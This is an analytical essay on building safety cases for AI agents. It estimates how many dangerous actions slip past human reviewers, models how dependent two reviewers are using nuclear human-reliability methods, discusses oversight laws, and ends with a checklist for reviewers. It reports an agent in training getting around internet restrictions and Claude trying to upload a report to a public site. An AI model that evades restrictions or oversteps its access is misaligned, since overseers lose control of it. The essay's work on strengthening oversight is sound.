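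An incident at OpenAI shows how much the delay between detecting a problem and stopping it can matter. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported, citing the company's account, that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job wasn't stopped for 2.5 hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. A safety case that considered only whether the monitor detected the problem would have left out the longest delay.

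In a 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. If a safety case says that "staff will not give the agent customer data", a reviewer should therefore ask what would physically prevent them from doing so.

### How many dangerous actions get through

The calculation at the centre of such a safety case is short:

dangerous actions that run = actions × share that are dangerous × (1 − detection rate)

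If one in 10,000 actions is dangerous, 200,000 actions a year will include about 20 dangerous ones. The company in the example assumed that its engineers would catch 90% of these, so two would run each year. If the engineers catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, about 17 will run.

Use may also grow more than the company expected. This table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

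| | Actions | Dangerous | Detection rate | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the company assumed | 200,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Engineers catch far less | 200,000 | 20 | 13.6% | 17 |
| The company also uses the agent twice as much | 400,000 | 40 | 13.6% | 35 |
| Staff also give it riskier work | 400,000 | 80 | 13.6% | 69 |

Each of these errors is plausible. The median forecast of AI companies' revenue in the AI Digest survey was too low by a factor of 1.9, which is about the same as underestimating use by half. But the errors multiply, so together they make the result 35 times worse than the company assumed. They may well occur together, because a team that likes its agent will probably use it more, give it harder jobs and check it less.

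The claim that no more than five dangerous commands a year would get through was reasonable on the original assumptions. If dangerous commands arrive independently and an average of two a year get through, the company will stay within its limit in about 98% of years. If the average is 17, it will stay within the limit in fewer than one year in a thousand.

Overestimating the detection rate does the most damage when the assumed rate is high. If the company assumed engineers would catch 90% of dangerous commands and they catch 80%, twice as many run as it expected. If it assumed 13.6% and they catch 3.6%, the estimate is also ten points too high, but only about 12% more run. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of safety cases that rely on people catching nearly everything. Where the rate is already low, finding out how much people will use the system or making dangerous actions rarer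 is usually more useful. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the agent in the example could propose a dangerous command only once in about 86,000 if no more than two are to run.

The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes. Buhl's sample case treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose a developer estimates the chance at 5 in 10 million without human review, and expects reviewers to stop 90% of the attempts that would lead to such an event. The remaining risk is then half the limit, but if reviewers stop only 13.6%, it is more than four times the limit. Nobody can measure probabilities this small directly, so the decision would depend on the assumed share of attempts that reviewers stop, which a study could test for a few thousand dollars.

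### When two reviewers miss the same thing

A natural remedy is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous commands, both will miss only 1% if the second is no more likely to miss the commands that the first missed than any others. Usually she is more likely to miss them, because both reviewers find the same commands confusing, both are tired at the end of the day, and she may relax if she knows that a colleague has already approved a command.

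Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes that could contribute to an accident. An analyst breaks a procedure into steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and gives each step a basic error probability. She adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and then for dependence, meaning the effect of one failure on the chance of the next. The results go into a model of the whole plant. Leaving out dependence can make the estimated probabilities far too small. For example, if three people's checks each fail 1% of the time and are treated as independent, all three would fail together once in a million tries. The real rate is probably higher because people who work together influence each other.

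The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation, as explained by Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Here N is the second person's usual chance of missing an error:

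| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Both miss, if N is 10% for each |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% |

Under high dependence the second reviewer misses (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 55%, of what the first missed, and 10% of 55% is 5.5%. All five equations have the same form:

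P(second misses | first missed) = N + k(1 − N)

The number k is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can read k as the share of cases in which the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake; in the rest, she judges for herself. In the million-to-one example, if each check has high dependence on the one before, all three fail about once in 390 tries.

An analyst picks the level of dependence by asking how close together the checks are in time and place, whether the same sort of person does both, and whether both use the same information. Two engineers who read the same agent-written summary would count as highly dependent. Dependence should fall if the second engineer can't see the first one's decision, or if she runs the command on a copy of the system while the first reads the code.

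Choosing a THERP level depends heavily on judgement, so two analysts can choose different levels for the same job. The method was also designed for steps within one task, though analysts often apply it to separate tasks. A company can't use it to find out how dependent its reviewers are, but it does show how much that dependence matters, and it gives a reviewer a sensible figure to use when a company has no data.

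Anthropic's planted-error test allows a rough measurement, since people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. The equations can show how many they would have caught at each level of dependence, using the testers' overall miss rate of 86.4% as N:

| Dependence between the check and the testers | Expected catches among the 116 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 16 |
| Moderate | 13 or 14 |
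| High | 8 |
| Complete | 0 |
| Observed | 6 |

The result is a little worse than high dependence, with k at about 0.6. If people's misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have had less than a 1% chance of catching 6 or fewer. But 6 is a small number, so k could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.85. The testers and the check never saw each other's decisions, so hiding one reviewer's decision from another doesn't guarantee independence.

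Suppose the company with 20 dangerous commands a year uses an automated check that catches 89% of them, followed by an engineer whom it expects to catch 90% of the rest. In its safety case, the company would predict that one dangerous command gets through every four or five years. Anthropic's joint results suggest about two a year. Most of that gap comes from the engineer's low detection rate, and a smaller part from dependence. If the engineer did catch 90% of dangerous commands overall but was highly dependent on the check, she would miss 55% of those the check missed, and about one a year would get through.

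### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee an algorithm, usually without requiring anyone to measure how many errors that person catches. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some ban decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research shows people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, since they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. He concludes that the policies make it acceptable to adopt flawed algorithms, because everyone believes a person will catch the mistakes. They also let the agency and the vendor blame the overseeing official when something goes wrong.

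In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score at sentencing, provided that it wasn't the deciding factor and that judges received written warnings about its limits. The ruling depends on judges giving the score the right amount of weight, but the court didn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

Green's first step holds for only some kinds of oversight. Testers who missed 86% of dangerous commands and radiologists who went along with wrong mammogram ratings both support it. But online data checkers caught 82% of digit errors, and in the Swedish screening trial radiologists working with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. His second step is harder to test, because we would have to know whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm if nobody had promised oversight, and some agencies would have bought it anyway, without oversight.

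His proposed remedy doesn't depend on the second step. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and give empirical evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification. The agency's justification and evidence are close to what a good safety case contains. Anthropic did something similar when it tested manual approval, found that it caught little and changed the default. However, the company judged its own evidence, and no public body had to approve the change.

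The European Union's AI Act takes the approach Green criticises, in more detail than most. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

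Awareness is a weak safeguard against automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid was sometimes wrong and still usually followed it when it contradicted their instruments. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could write excellent training material on automation bias without knowing what share its overseers do catch.

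For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separation matters because two reviewers who each miss 10% of false matches will together let 1% through if they are independent, but 5.5% if they are highly dependent. Even reviewers in different rooms won't be fully independent, because both will be looking at the same pair of similar faces.

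The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A company should check which dates are in force when it signs its safety case.

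### Stepping in only when it matters

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy contains a reply to much of this criticism. It argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can see what the agent is doing and step in when it matters.

At the largest scale, developers may have to rely on safeguards other than human approval of each action. OpenAI's document gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and notes that a vast number of actions in training happen without a person looking at each one. No company could hire enough people to approve them all. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating its models and monitoring them automatically. Staff who use its coding agent generally have to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

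The reply is plausible, but it replaces one detection rate with several other quantities:

P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(right decision | flagged) × P(in time)

Suppose the automated check flags 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in its test, people make the right decision about 90% of the flagged actions, and 90% of those decisions come in time. Together, the check and the people would stop 72% of dangerous actions, so 5 or 6 of the company's 20 dangerous commands would run, far fewer than the 17 that would run if engineers approved each command as Anthropic's testers did. Of the three rates, only the 89% was measured, so a company that makes this argument needs evidence for the other two.

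People may do much better than 13.6% on flagged actions, because danger is less rare among them. If the check also flags 0.5% of safe actions (an invented figure), the company will get about 1,018 flags a year, 18 of them for dangerous actions. An engineer is more likely to stay alert when one in 57 actions is dangerous than when one in 10,000 is. But doctors override most drug alerts, even though a far larger share of those are worth heeding, so an alert doesn't guarantee attention. A planted-error test on flagged actions would show how well engineers judge them, and would take less of their time than a test on all actions.

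The safety case also depends on what happens when nobody responds. If the system holds a flagged action until someone approves it, an engineer who is asleep or in a meeting does no harm, but if it only sends an alert, the action goes ahead. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and prompted the user for instructions, so the user's delay did no harm. This is a success that the company chose to publish, and it does not show how many similar actions the check let through.

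OpenAI's September incident is a better test, because things went wrong. The flag worked and a person looked at it quickly, but stopping the job took hours. The company now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This removes the delay after the order, but not the time people take to give it. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, as happened in September, the system now stops the job automatically and calls the security team. The safety case for that failure no longer needs a forecast of how fast people decide, but it does need evidence that the monitoring detects the failure.

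Stepping in afterwards doesn't help if an action can't be undone, such as a payment or a leak of customer data. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. An agent that takes 200,000 actions a year would take 1,600 irreversible ones at that rate, or six or seven each working day. An engineer could read those properly and leave the rest to the check. That is a much more believable job for a person, provided the software can tell which actions are irreversible.

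Automated checks need retesting too. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Even after an improvement, a company that relies on an older measurement would be wrong about which attacks get through.

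### A checklist for the reviewer

Someone who has to approve a safety case may have an afternoon to read it. These six questions deal with the parts that depend on human behaviour:

1. **Did anyone measure the detection rate?** Look for a planted-error test with the number of errors, their kinds and the misses. Approval logs, training certificates and job descriptions don't count. A claim of 90% needs at least 29 independent planted errors with no misses.

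2. **Were the people in the test like the people who will do the work?** Volunteers from the team that built the agent may catch twice as many errors as contractors on a night shift. If the groups differ, ask the company to adjust the estimate and explain how, or to run the test again.

3. **Does the claim survive the whole range?** Work out the number of dangerous actions at the bottom of the range for detection and the top of the range for use. For engineers who catch between 1% and 25%, between 15 and 20 of every 20 dangerous commands get through. If only the middle of the range meets the target, the company hasn't shown that the system is safe enough.

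4. **Has the company multiplied safeguards together?** Ask for a test of them on the same errors, and count the errors that all of them miss. If there is no such test, use high dependence and see whether the claim still holds. Do the same for an automated check followed by a person.

5. **When does the safety case expire?** It should name a date and the events that end it sooner, such as a new model, a changed default or more use than the company planned for. Buhl's sample case includes a margin for a year of improvements in capability, and requires a new case once the model exceeds it. A company could do the same for people, for example by making its case valid for up to 300,000 actions a year and a detection rate of at least 10%. If nobody is responsible for checking those two numbers, the case is what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

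6. **What if people catch nothing?** Set the detection rate to zero and repeat the calculation. In the example, an automated check that stops 89% would still leave about two dangerous commands a year, within the company's limit of five. Without the check, all 20 would run, and the company would need to restrict what the agent can reach or make its actions reversible before switching it on.
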